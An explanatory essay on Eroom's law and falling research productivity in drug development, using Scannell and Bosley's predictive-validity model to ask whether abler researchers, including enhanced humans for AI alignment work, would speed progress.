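# Eroom's Law and Other Fields Where More Research Talent Did Not Speed Progress

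## When more researchers do not mean faster progress

Research productivity is the progress a field makes, such as new drugs or denser computer chips, divided by the research effort it uses. Economists have found that it has fallen for decades in nearly every field they have examined. Several of those fields kept progressing only because firms and governments put in more and more people and money.

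Drug development is the clearest example. Between 1950 and 2010, drug companies gained far better tools, such as automated compound screening and computational chemistry, often at a tiny fraction of the old cost. Over the same period, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold, according to Scannell in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

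The puzzle bears on a current dispute about artificial intelligence. Alignment research tries to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some people who fear the worst from AI think this problem is too hard for today's scientists, and they propose raising human intelligence until people can solve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Why would making humans smarter help?* on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their book. They add that companies would first have to stop building frontier AI and leave the enhanced researchers years or decades to work. Critics reply that research is not short of ability. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, blames "structural barriers" and the slow growth of institutions. It is about alignment research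 done by AI systems rather than by smarter people, but it disputes much the same premise.

Fields that trained and hired researchers for decades are a good place to find out who is right. The large reservation is that most of them tried hiring more people, while the proposal is to have more capable ones.

### One line of accounting

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split progress into two factors:

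**progress = research productivity × effective researchers**

The equation holds by construction, because research productivity is calculated by dividing measured progress by measured effort. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of around 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind that growth had risen 18-fold by 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

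That quotient is a residual, meaning whatever is left over after the division. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, a draft essay for the Roots of Progress site, points out that it may not measure a single thing. It would fall if ideas were being used up, but also if trials were slower, a laboratory test were worse, the funding system backed the wrong projects, or there were a long delay between invention and use. Because each of these could produce the same number, a falling curve on its own is poor evidence for any particular cause.

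Measured research productivity also depends on what one counts as progress. For chips, Bloom and colleagues use the percentage growth rate, which can mislead newcomers. The Roots of Progress essay gives the example of a firm that doubles its sales force each year, from five people to ten, while each person keeps selling a million dollars' worth. Sales double each year, so the growth rate stays the same, and dividing it by the size of the team makes "productivity" appear to halve. The economists chose this measure because they want to know whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth, as many models of the economy assume. But research productivity can fall by this measure while each scientist finds as much as ever in absolute terms. For drugs, they instead count the number of new approvals each year, because approvals show little trend. Falls in research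 productivity are therefore not directly comparable between fields.

The second factor, the number of effective researchers, is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. If a skilled worker earns $100,000 a year, a laboratory that spends $50 million a year has 500 effective researchers, even if it employs 200 people and spends the rest on machines. A company that runs a bigger clinical trial therefore gains effective researchers without hiring more scientists. The measure uses wages rather than prices because wages rise as a country grows richer. If research were measured in dollars, research productivity would appear to fall even in an economy where a fixed number of researchers sustained growth forever.

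Weighting by pay also means that if a field hires its best people first, the weaker ones hired later earn less and so add less to the count. Bloom and colleagues treat this as a built-in correction for declining talent, but its accuracy depends on how closely pay tracks talent. Their wage series is the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, in which case the series understates how fast the price of a given level of talent has risen. They reran everything with GDP per person in place of the wage and got similar results.

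### Number, ability and testing

People who argue about slow science often treat more researchers, more capable researchers, and better ways to test whether an idea works as the same change. The equation has no separate term for any of them.

Hiring more researchers at the same wage raises the count of effective researchers proportionally. Progress may not rise as much, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Growth economists account for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of three-quarters, which Bloom and colleagues try as a check, doubling the number of researchers produces about 1.7 times as many ideas.

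Researcher ability is how good individuals are at producing and judging ideas. The researcher count reflects some of it through pay. But a scientist who contributes as much as ten colleagues rarely earns ten times as much, so the rest of her contribution is measured as research productivity, along with the effects of other factors.

Testing is the least visible of the three. Validation means finding out whether an idea works in the setting that matters, such as in patients, in a reactor that produces power, or in an AI system that people use. This is usually slow and expensive and sometimes dangerous, so researchers first use a cheaper or safer proxy test, such as trying a drug in mice before patients. How well a proxy stands in depends on its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores on the proxy and their results in the setting that matters. The term comes from Scannell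 and Bosley (2016), who chose it in *When Quality Beats Quantity* partly because biomedical researchers already use "validation" in too many senses. They also point out that nearly every decision in drug research is tested only against the next proxy. Laboratory results are checked in animal studies, and animal results are checked in early trials. Only the few candidates that pass every stage reach the regulator.

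Scannell and Bosley count anything that ranks candidates as a source of predictions, including the "gut feelings" of an expert chemist. A researcher's judgement is therefore a proxy test with its own predictive validity. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint that people have not reached the level at which thinking they have solved alignment correlates strongly with having solved it. They hope above all that enhancement will produce researchers whose confidence is a good sign that they are right.

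A field's binding constraint is the input that would speed progress most if there were more of it, while adding more of the others does little. Scannell thinks that in drug research this constraint is largely the supply of laboratory models that predict what happens in patients. He argues that therapeutic ideas are easy to propose and that unexploited drug targets are plentiful. If he is right, a company that hires more chemists mostly gets more drug candidates to test with the same unreliable models.

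The historical record mostly shows what happened when fields added researchers. Spending and head counts rose while progress per unit of effort fell. That is decent evidence that a field cannot count on more people to bring proportionally more progress. It is much weaker evidence about abler people, because nobody ran that experiment. There is some evidence about ability in the record, since a field that grows tenfold probably gains some exceptional people even if its average falls, and progress per head kept falling regardless. But these people came from the same human range as before and arrived with many ordinary recruits, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind people a step or two beyond Einstein. Abler people may also speed up a field limited by its tests if they improve the tests, for example by inventing better laboratory models.

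### How much ability could matter

Suppose that an idea takes one year to think up and nine years to test, that one idea in ten succeeds, and that researchers work on one idea at a time. Each cycle lasts ten years and a success takes ten cycles on average, so the expected wait is 100 years. In general:

**expected wait = (thinking time + testing time) ÷ chance of success**

| Change | Years per idea | Ideas tested, on average | Expected wait |
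|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 years |
| Thinking twice as fast | 9.5 | 10 | 95 years |
| Thinking in no time at all | 9 | 10 | 90 years |
| Testing twice as fast | 5.5 | 10 | 55 years |
| Twice the chance of success | 10 | 5 | 50 years |

A researcher who thinks twice as fast shortens the cycle only from 10 years to 9.5, and even infinitely fast thought would shorten it only to 9. A researcher whose ideas succeed twice as often halves the average wait for a success. Both are abler, so how much ability matters in a field with slow tests depends on what the ability improves.

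The researcher could reach the higher success rate in two ways. If she has better ideas, so that two in ten are good, the 50 years in the table is right. If her ideas are no better but she can rule out five of the nine bad ones without testing them, she tests five ideas instead of ten but still has to think up all ten. That takes ten years of thinking and 45 of testing, or 55 years in all. In this second case, faster thinking helps a bit more than it did before, because thinking takes up a larger share of the total time.

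A similar division appears in the debate on alignment. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly taking over technical execution and that the scarce resource is judgement about which questions to ask and which directions matter. In the example, this means that each idea takes less work but the share of good ideas doesn't change.

More researchers do help in this field. If ten teams work side by side on independent ideas, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given ten-year round is about 65%, so the expected wait drops to around 15 years. It can never drop below ten, however many teams there are. But research productivity falls by roughly a third, because ten times the effort brings success only about 6.5 times sooner. The field needs only one success, so a second one in the same round adds nothing, and productivity falls even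 though ideas are no harder to find and the staff are no weaker. Doubling a single team's success rate would double research productivity with no extra effort.

Much of this depends on the assumption that researchers handle one idea at a time. If they instead think up the next idea while the last one is being tested, and have enough money to start testing every idea as soon as it is ready, a new idea enters testing every year. The successful one comes along after ten years on average and takes nine more to test, so the wait is 19 years. Thinking twice as fast cuts the wait to 14 years, though the field must then pay for 18 tests at a time instead of nine. The saving is five years, as before, but that is now about a quarter of the wait instead of a twentieth. Doubling the success rate also cuts the wait to 14 years. Faster thinking therefore helps far more when tests can overlap, which depends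 on the budget and on how much researchers must learn from each failure before the next idea is worth trying.

The arithmetic also assumes that a field can fail nine times and keep going. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a post in favour of human intelligence amplification (HIA), tsvibt (2025) says this is false for the most powerful AI systems, because everyone dies if the first attempt goes wrong. On that view, only the chance of success on the first attempt matters, and the average wait is irrelevant. Extra speed only allows more thinking beforehand, and extra teams may only add chances to get it wrong. Ability would then matter more than in any row of the table, provided it raises the chance of success when there are no failed attempts to learn from.

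## Eroom's law: the falling output of drug research

In 2012 Jack Scannell, then an analyst at the investment firm Sanford Bernstein, published *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* with Blanckley, Boldon and Warrington. They reported that the number of new drugs reaching the US market per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named the pattern Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

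Others had noticed the slowdown much earlier. Scannell points to Steward and Wibberley's 1980 *Nature* article, "Drug innovation: What's slowing it down?"

### What the curve measures

The output in the calculation is the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year. Only drugs with a new active ingredient count, including biologics (medicines that come from living cells), so new doses and new uses of old drugs are excluded.

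The input is what drug and biotechnology companies spent on research and development, including on failed projects. The figures come from PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, as Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024) explain in *Counting Clinical Trials*. Scannell and his co-authors adjusted the spending for inflation, because rising prices alone would have made research look less productive.

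The 2012 paper puts the total fall at about 80-fold, and Scannell's later essay for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, puts it at about a hundredfold. The two estimates imply similar rates of decline. Over 60 years, an 80-fold fall means halving about every nine and a half years, and a hundredfold fall means halving about every nine years.

The FDA approved about 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010, so nearly all of the fall in new drugs per dollar comes from higher spending. If approvals were constant, a halving every nine years would mean that spending grew about 8% a year faster than inflation for six decades.

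Some of that growth was higher pay for scientists, which the count of effective researchers adjusts for but Eroom's law does not. If scientists' pay had risen 1.5% a year faster than inflation, this would account for a factor of about 2.4 over the 60 years, leaving a fall of about 40-fold.

Meanwhile the tools improved enormously, including automated screening and computational chemistry. Scientists invented DNA sequencing, which then improved faster than computer chips did. They also made X-ray crystallography, which reveals the shape of a protein, far easier. Either these tools sped up steps that were not holding the field back, or something else got worse fast enough to cancel the gains.

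### Four suspected causes

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. The first, "better than the Beatles", is competition from old drugs. The name comes from imagining how a songwriter would struggle if every new song had to be better than the Beatles', and the Beatles' records were free and nobody tired of them. New drugs face similar competition because an old drug works just as well after its patent expires but often sells for about a tenth of the price. These cheap copies, called generics, rose from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% now.

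Companies discovered and launched nearly all antibiotics before 1970, for example, so a new one must compete with cheap older drugs that mostly still work. Companies have moved instead to diseases that have resisted treatment for longer, such as advanced Alzheimer's and some cancers that have spread. Patients benefit from the older drugs, but the industry's past successes make its next drug harder to find.

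Scannell and his co-authors called another cause the "cautious regulator". In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The US Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which required companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Later scandals led to further requirements, and regulators seldom relax them. Trials therefore cost more, and a drug is less likely to pass.

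Scannell has since had second thoughts about the name. In an interview with Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he says that it seems to blame the regulator, though regulators probably reflect what society expects. Doctors in the 1950s often treated patients as "experimental material". This may have been a very productive way to find drugs, but few people would want it back. Some of the fall in productivity comes from protecting patients.

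The "throw money at it" tendency is the habit of responding to problems by adding staff and money. Companies could afford this because research had been so profitable. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but now it spends more on research than it earns in profit. Large budgets were also a sign of status.

Cancer research looks like a recent case. High American prices have drawn a great deal of money, and by 2018 companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, many aimed at the same few biological targets. Scannell suspects that the average company in the field earns little, though he has seen no proper analysis. He said in an interview quoted in the article *Cancer medicines* that as long as a few firms are winning, "it's very hard for other people to walk away from the game".

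The last cause is the "basic research–brute force bias", the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and the mass testing of compounds raise the odds that a drug will work in people. Lubroth notes that those odds stayed flat for fifty years.

Scannell gives an example from the early 1970s, when James Black's team was developing drugs that reduce stomach acid. Warrington, who was on the team, recalls that it tested compounds in live animals. A single experiment showed how much acid the stomach made, how the body handled the drug and what side effects it had. Each round was slow, expensive and limited to a few compounds, but very informative.

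By the 1980s and 1990s, companies preferred a more standard approach in which they chose one protein as the target, used machines to find the compounds that bound it most strongly, and left the more complicated biology until later. In the early days this often produced compounds that bound the target well but did badly at everything else, and by then chemists could not repair them. The cheaper tests were quick but poorly predicted what would happen in patients.

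### Is researcher ability among them?

None of the four causes is about how able individual researchers are. Competition from generics and stricter regulation make the task harder for everyone. The "throw money at it" tendency concerns staff numbers and budgets, and is the closest thing in the paper to an experiment in hiring more researchers. The extra spending increased the amount of work but not the number of new drugs.

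The brute-force bias is the cause most closely related to ability, because it is an error of judgement that better judges might have made less often. Scannell's account gives some reason to doubt that better judges would have helped. He told Lubroth that the people in drug companies who understood disease models (the animals and cell cultures used to test drugs) generally knew much more about them than he did, but that their working environment made them throw that knowledge away. Staff seldom admit that the models in their area are poor, because they fear that managers will cut their programmes. If that is typical, these companies had people who could see the problem but gave them little reason to say so.

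This is one consultant's testimony, and the absence of ability from the list is weak evidence that ability does not matter. The curve includes no measure of ability, so nobody could have determined its effect from the data. No one has divided the hundredfold fall among the causes in a way the field accepts. Scannell complains that the literature offers a great many possible causes but has not ranked them well enough.

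### What the curve leaves out

Counting approvals gives every new drug the same weight, although drugs differ greatly in value. The messenger RNA vaccines for COVID-19 helped billions of people return to normal life, while most new drugs improve a little on existing treatments and earn little money. A year with one great drug and nineteen minor ones has the same count as a year with twenty minor ones, so averages and trends in approvals can mislead.

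Counting the years of healthy life that new drugs add would come closer to measuring what people want from medicine, but Scannell thinks nobody can do this precisely. Doctors take years or decades to learn how best to use a drug, and diagnosis and surgery change in the meantime, so it is hard to tell which gains come from the drug.

FDA approval now requires good evidence that a drug works, which it did not in 1955. Research spending today therefore pays for that evidence as well as the drug, but the curve measures only the number of drugs. This makes the early decades look more productive than they were, although nobody has worked out by how much.

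Financial returns avoid some of these problems, because a drug that helps many people usually earns more than one that helps few. The industry's returns on research were high and fairly stable from the 1960s until about 2000, even though the number of drugs per billion dollars was falling steeply, because profits were growing. Since then, profits have not kept pace with research costs, and returns have dropped to roughly the level of other industries.

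Samples of well-known companies tend to show falling returns even when returns across the industry are not falling. Analysts notice a company because it has just had a big success, and its later results drift back towards the average. Eroom's law largely avoids this problem because it uses totals for the whole industry.

Durvasula and colleagues call the evidence for Eroom's law "quite thin" because the spending totals come from a trade association and there are few other sources to check them against. Companies that argue against price controls have a reason to report high costs, but exaggerating by a constant factor would not change the trend. To explain the whole fall, the exaggeration would have had to grow about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, which is hard to believe.

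Estimates of the cost of developing a drug vary widely. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, put the average for 2000 to 2018 at $172.7 million. This rises to $515.8 million when failed projects are included, and to $879.3 million when the cost of tying up investors' money for years is also included. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review in *Drug Discovery Today*, gives a current figure of more than $3.5 billion. Much of the debate over whether drugs have recently become more expensive to develop is about which of these methods to trust.

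### What has happened since 2010

The 2012 paper used data up to 2010, and the trend seems to have changed at almost exactly that point. *Revisiting Eroom's Law* (Conde, Pande and Richardson, 2020) makes this observation in discussing *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Ringel and colleagues, including Scannell. Annual approvals have roughly doubled from their old level. The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024, according to the *Mid-Year Review* (2025) from DCAT, a trade association for drug manufacturing. The research contractor Charles River reports 46 for 2025, against 20 in 2005.

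Research spending grew as well, so the number of drugs per billion dollars improved much less. Scannell calls the change a modest uptick in his OECD essay, and in the later interview he says the number has "bumped around flat". In *Talking About Eroom's Law*, the blogger tlint101 recalculated the curve with FDA approvals and PhRMA spending up to 2024, and found about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars ($2.5 billion per drug) between 2012 and 2015 and a small rise from the late 2010s. Nobody has reviewed this calculation, and it depends on the spending data that Durvasula and colleagues distrust, but it agrees with Scannell's reading.

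Even a flat line is a break with the past, because if the old halving had continued, a billion dollars in 2025 would have bought less than a third as many new drugs as in 2010.

Durvasula and colleagues reach a similar result by counting clinical trials instead of dollars. Bloom and colleagues had searched a database of medical papers for keywords and found that the number of trials was rising. But their search also caught articles that only discuss trials, such as reviews, and the number of those was growing fast. Durvasula and colleagues used large language models to label a sample of papers, then trained smaller models on the labels to sort the rest, with error rates below 5%. They found about 150,000 reports of drug trials from 2010 to 2022, with a stable number each year. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to reject the idea that productivity has been stable since 2010.

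Their broader claim, that little evidence remains for a persistent decline, goes further than their data. Their count begins in the year when the fall in Eroom's curve ended, so it cannot refute the decline over the six decades before. For the years from 2000, they rely on cost estimates by Sertkaya and colleagues, which they read as roughly constant. Their count is a good reason to stop citing the growth in trials as evidence that the decline continues.

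It is less clear whether the improvement will last. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* draws on the accounts of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials between 2012 and 2023. It also finds that efficiency has stabilised recently, but casts doubt on whether a sustained turnaround has begun, because too many drugs still fail in late trials, the most expensive stage.

The accounting firm Deloitte has tracked financial returns since 2010. Each year it looks at the drugs that large companies have in late-stage trials, currently those of the 20 biggest spenders, and compares forecast profits with research costs. The result is a rate of return, like the interest rate on a savings account. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* and Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* give these figures:

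| Year | Projected return | Main influence, according to Deloitte |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% | Very high sales of a few drugs |
| 2014 | 7.2% | A cluster of valuable drugs in late trials |
| 2019 | 1.5% | Rising costs and smaller sales forecasts |
| 2021 | 6.8% | COVID-19 products |
| 2022 | 1.2% | COVID-19 products leaving the pipeline |
| 2025 | 7.0% | Drugs for obesity and diabetes |
| 2025, without GLP-1 drugs | 2.9% | |

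Most of the recovery in returns comes from GLP-1 drugs, which treat obesity and diabetes by imitating a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Excluding these drugs, returns fell from 3.8% in 2024 to 2.9% in 2025. The average cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $2.23 billion to $2.67 billion over the same year. Half of the companies had returns below 4.0%.

The collapse in 2022 suggests that the current return is fragile. COVID-19 products left Deloitte's calculation when regulators approved them, because it covers only drugs still in development. The current GLP-1 drugs will leave it the same way, and the return will drop unless something equally valuable replaces them. These drugs may help a great many people, but each counts as only one approval under Eroom's law, so they barely affect that measure.

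The number of drugs in development measures work in progress rather than results. Lloyd (2026), in *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026*, counted 22,940 for the data company Citeline in January 2026, 3.9% fewer than a year before. Apart from a dip of 24 drugs in 2011, it was the first fall since the mid-1990s. Most of the fall is probably an artefact, because Citeline had postponed its usual removal of inactive drugs while it rebuilt its systems, which inflated the 2025 count, and then cleared the backlog. The fall was almost entirely in drugs that had not yet reached human trials. The number in phase III, the last stage of trials, rose by 8.8%.

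In 2010 the same database held 9,737 drugs. The pipeline has since more than doubled and approvals have about doubled, so companies get roughly as many new drugs from each candidate as they did then, which fits a flat curve.

It fits less well with the stable number of trials that Durvasula and colleagues found, since Lloyd reports that the number of drugs in early human trials has risen steadily for two decades. The two counts cover different things. Published trials include academic studies of old drugs, and many company trials appear in journals years later or never. Neither source shows which count better measures the industry's effort.

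Drugs for rare diseases account for a good part of the rise in approvals. Ringel and colleagues found that as approvals rose, the number of eligible patients per new drug fell. Rare-disease drugs made up 36% of the late-stage drugs in Deloitte's 2025 sample but only 18% of their projected value. A newly approved drug now often treats only a few thousand people, so counting approvals probably overstates how much medicine has improved since 2010.

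Scannell traces the shift to genetics. Many rare diseases come from a fault in a single gene, which modern methods can identify. Researchers can then find the patients who have the fault and build a laboratory model that shares it. Such a model predicts fairly well whether a drug will help those patients. Common diseases seldom have such a simple cause, and genetic methods have been much less useful in producing good models of them.

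## How weak tests of drug candidates cancel out better tools

Scannell and Bosley tried to quantify how much the quality of a laboratory model matters. They concluded that a slight fall in the quality of the tests can cancel a huge rise in the number of compounds a company can try.

### A search with few good answers

Their model treats drug research as a search through a large pool of candidates, such as chemical compounds or proteins that a drug might act on. Some number of candidates, A, would win approval if a company made every decision perfectly and never ran out of money. The remaining number, U, would fail regardless, and U is far larger than A.

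Nobody can try the whole pool on people, so companies put candidates through a series of stages, each more expensive per candidate than the last: discovery, then preclinical work in cells and animals, then clinical trials. At each stage researchers score the candidates, set a threshold and drop everything below it. Two rates describe how well this works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good candidates that get through, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad candidates that get through. Among the survivors, the ratio of good to bad, Q, is

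**Q = (A/U) × (TPR/FPR)**

The next stage starts from this Q and multiplies it by its own TPR/FPR, so the effects compound.

In an invented example, a company has one good candidate for every 1,000 bad ones, and three rounds of laboratory and animal tests each keep half of the good candidates and 5% of the bad. Each round improves the ratio tenfold, so the company ends with one good candidate for every bad one. If each round keeps 10% of the bad ones instead, the ratio improves only fivefold each time and ends at one good candidate for every eight bad. The company would then pay for eight failures in human trials per success instead of one. In both cases it also rejects seven-eighths of the good candidates and never learns which they were.

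### What a correlation of 0.1 is worth

The gap between the two rates depends on the test's predictive validity, which Scannell and Bosley define as how closely the test's ranking of the candidates would match the final outcome if samples were large enough to remove chance error. It is measured as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Predictive validity is different from reliability, which is whether repeating the test gives the same result. A mouse experiment can be perfectly repeatable and still rank drugs in the wrong order for people.

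A company can also improve its odds by setting a stricter threshold for accepting candidates, but it then has to test more of them. To accept only the top thousandth, researchers have to test about a thousand for each one they accept. The model therefore treats the threshold and the number screened as the same quantity.

The main result is that, over much of the range that matters in early drug research, increasing the correlation by 0.1 raises the share of accepted candidates that are good more than screening ten times as many does, and sometimes as much as screening 100 times as many. A 2022 follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, works through a case in which one candidate in 1,000 is good. If a company screens 10,000 candidates for each one it picks, the pick has a 5% chance of being good when the correlation is 0.4 and a 10% chance when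 it is 0.5. To reach 10% at 0.4, the company would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates.

Most biologists would regard a 40-fold increase in screening as a great success but would see little difference between two tests with correlations of 0.4 and 0.5.

Screening more candidates helps least when the test is poor, because most of the top scorers will be false positives no matter how many are screened. Running several mediocre tests in a row doesn't make up for the lack of a good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's simulations, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found a good candidate for every 14 screened. With two tests at 0.7, it took 33 candidates to find a good one, and with three at 0.6, it took 70 and the chosen candidates were still worse. Adding a second test can even lower the quality of the chosen candidates if its results correlate strongly with those of the first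 test but only weakly with results in patients. Agreement between a cell test and a mouse test is therefore not enough reason to trust either.

### A simplified case

The full model needs a computer, but a simplified version of it fits on one line. Suppose that each candidate has a true value in patients, and that these values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and a standard deviation of one. Researchers score N candidates with a test whose correlation with true value is ρ, then pick the one with the highest score. On average, the true value of their pick is

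**μ + ρ × m(N)**

Here m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.5 for 100 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. The top-scoring candidate usually leads partly because it is better and partly by luck, and ρ is the fraction of its lead that is real.

With μ set to zero, the formula gives:

| Candidates screened | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
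|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

If a company screens 10,000 drug candidates with a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true effectiveness, the top scorer will on average be 1.93 standard deviations more effective than the average candidate. With a correlation of 0.6, screening only 1,000 candidates gives about the same result, 1.95. With a correlation of 0.4, the company would need to screen about a million. These figures assume that test scores and true effectiveness are normally distributed.

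Scannell and colleagues think something like this happened with antibiotics. In 1932 Gerhard Domagk, who had perhaps a few hundred dyes to work with, tested them on infected mice and found the first of the compounds that led to Prontosil, the first widely useful antibacterial drug. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screening campaigns against bacterial proteins, with up to 500,000 compounds in each, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth taking into human trials. Other companies did no better. A screen against an isolated protein would have rejected Domagk's early compound, which did nothing to bacteria in a dish because the body has to convert it into its active form.

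If Domagk's mice had a correlation of 0.8 and the later screens 0.2, the formula gives 2.2 for the best of 200 compounds and about 1.1 for the best of ten million. Nobody measured these correlations; the researchers chose them to show that this explanation is possible. The later companies also wanted drugs that would kill many kinds of bacteria, which is harder, and their compound collections were poorly suited to the job. Scannell and colleagues think these two factors explain less than the tests do, since Domagk had a limited range of compounds to choose from and companies found many broad-spectrum drugs between the 1940s and 1960s.

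### Where ability enters

Abler researchers could improve any of the three terms in the formula, with very different results.

If researchers have more ideas, the number of candidates rises. But when the correlation between test scores and true value is 0.5, going from 1,000 candidates to 2,000 raises the expected value of the top-scoring candidate by only about 0.1 standard deviations. A field gains roughly the same amount by hiring more people of the same kind.

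If they have better ideas, μ rises, and the value of the pick rises by the same amount. At a correlation of 0.5, raising μ by 0.3 helps about as much as going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000. Only this one of the three improvements still works when the test is worthless, because a random pick from a better pool is better on average. Bolder ideas can also help by making the candidates vary more in true value. The second term of the formula then grows in proportion, but only if the test can distinguish the good bold ideas from the bad ones.

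Better experiments raise ρ, the correlation between a candidate's test score and its true quality. The gain is larger when there are more candidates to choose from. Raising ρ by 0.1 increases the expected quality of the top-scoring candidate by 0.25 standard deviations with 100 candidates and by 0.39 with 10,000.

Stroke research shows how much room there can be to improve the design of drug tests. According to a 2007 review that Scannell and colleagues cite, at least 883 drugs had shown some benefit in animal models of stroke. Researchers had tried 97 of them in people and had clear evidence that two worked. One reason so few succeeded was a mismatch in timing that researchers could spot without new technology. In 19 animal studies of the drug tirilazad, researchers typically gave it ten minutes after the stroke began, while patients in the failed human trials typically received it after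 five hours.

Scientists isolated the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but could not grow it reliably in cells, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. A decade later, after many false leads, Lohmann and colleagues built a replicon, a shortened version of the virus's genetic material that copies itself inside laboratory cells. Drug companies used replicons to develop the first wave of drugs that attack the virus directly, and these drugs cure most patients. The replicon left out part of the virus, so it imitated the disease less completely than infected cells would have. It worked because it kept the part the drugs had to block and gave a clear signal.

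A researcher's own judgement can also raise ρ if it adds information the test misses. Suppose a laboratory model has a correlation of 0.4 with results in patients, a chemist's hunches have a correlation of 0.3, and the two are uncorrelated. The best combination of them has a correlation of 0.5. This raises the table's value for 10,000 candidates from 1.54 to 1.93, a gain that would otherwise require screening about 80 times as many candidates. Chemists who trained together and trust the same mouse model would add much less, because their hunches would repeat the mouse results.

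### Why companies abandon their best models

Scannell and Bosley suspect that researchers have tended to stop using the most predictive disease models and keep the less predictive ones. A good model leads to good drugs, which become cheap generics. Companies then lose interest in the disease, and the model goes out of use. This happened to models of stomach acid after they had produced two families of ulcer drugs. A bad model produces no cure, so the disease still needs a drug and researchers keep using the model they have. The average quality of the models in use could therefore fall even if nobody made a worse one.

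Cancer research relied on poor models for decades. The US National Cancer Institute routinely screened compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells from 1955, and on 60 lines of human cancer cells from 1985. These cells grow fast, as childhood leukaemias do, and the drugs found with them can cure childhood leukaemia. But many other tumours grow slowly, and the same drugs gave little benefit to most people with advanced cancer. Researchers had known since the 1960s that growth rate predicts how a tumour responds. Habit seems to be part of the problem. In an interview for the second part of Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis*, Scannell said that researchers mostly use a model because a contractor already has it or because "it's the one your PhD supervisor used".

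Companies also have weak reasons to build better models. A company can patent a compound it invents, but if it builds a better disease model and uses it to prove that a protein is worth attacking, rivals can read the trial results, hire its staff and design their own compounds against the same protein. Gilead's hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir was so profitable that it caused a political row, yet few politicians had heard of replicons, the lab models that made such drugs possible. Scannell and colleagues also note that in March 2022 the ten largest contract research firms were worth about 7.5% as much as the ten largest drug companies, though this is a crude indicator because these firms mostly sell services rather than new models. The researchers would like groups of drug companies to pay for better models jointly. Several of them, including Scannell, have worked for or own shares in firms that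 would gain from such spending.

### How well the account holds up

The biggest weakness is that researchers can rarely measure predictive validity. To measure it properly, they would have to give people a large and representative set of candidates, including ones that failed in mice. Even telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes a sample of hundreds. Liver damage is one of the few areas where researchers can check a test, because people have already taken many drugs whose danger to the liver is known. In a talk with the same title as the 2022 paper, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell compared the best laboratory test available in about 2017 with the US drug regulator's danger ratings. The correlation was weak, and any cut-off would have rejected many safe drugs while passing some very toxic ones.

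Scannell and Bosley hypothesise that average predictive validity fell, but nobody has shown this directly. They criticise supporters of the "low-hanging fruit" explanation for concluding that the easy drugs are gone because new ones have become harder to find. Their own hypothesis is open to a similar criticism when someone concludes that the tests were bad because many drugs failed. It is stronger in cases such as stroke, where one can identify the fault in the test without looking at the result.

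The results can also depend on the assumption of a normal distribution. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and report that the results were often similar but sometimes differed. In the simplified formula, a larger search helps more if very good candidates are more common than a normal distribution allows. With exponential tails, and true value still rising in a straight line with the score, 10,000 candidates at a correlation of 0.5 give about 4.4 and 1,000 at 0.6 give 3.9, so the larger screen does better. But if the very highest scores come mostly from quirks of the test, large screens are even less useful than the table suggests.

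The rising cost of each candidate is the most serious rival explanation. Predictive validity affects how many candidates fail, but the failure rate has changed far too little to explain Eroom's law. Lubroth describes the odds of success in human trials as flat for fifty years, and Scannell and Bosley cite studies that found them somewhat worse than in the 1970s. Most of the hundredfold rise in spending per drug must therefore come from higher spending on each candidate, for instance because of larger trials, stricter rules and higher wages.

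Weak tests better explain why the new tools did not raise the success rate. In the 2022 worked case, a company that went from screening 1,000 candidates to 100,000, with the correlation steady at 0.5, should have raised its share of good picks from about 5% to 16%. If the correlation had fallen to 0.35 over the same period, the share would have stayed at 5%. A fall of that size would be almost impossible to notice.

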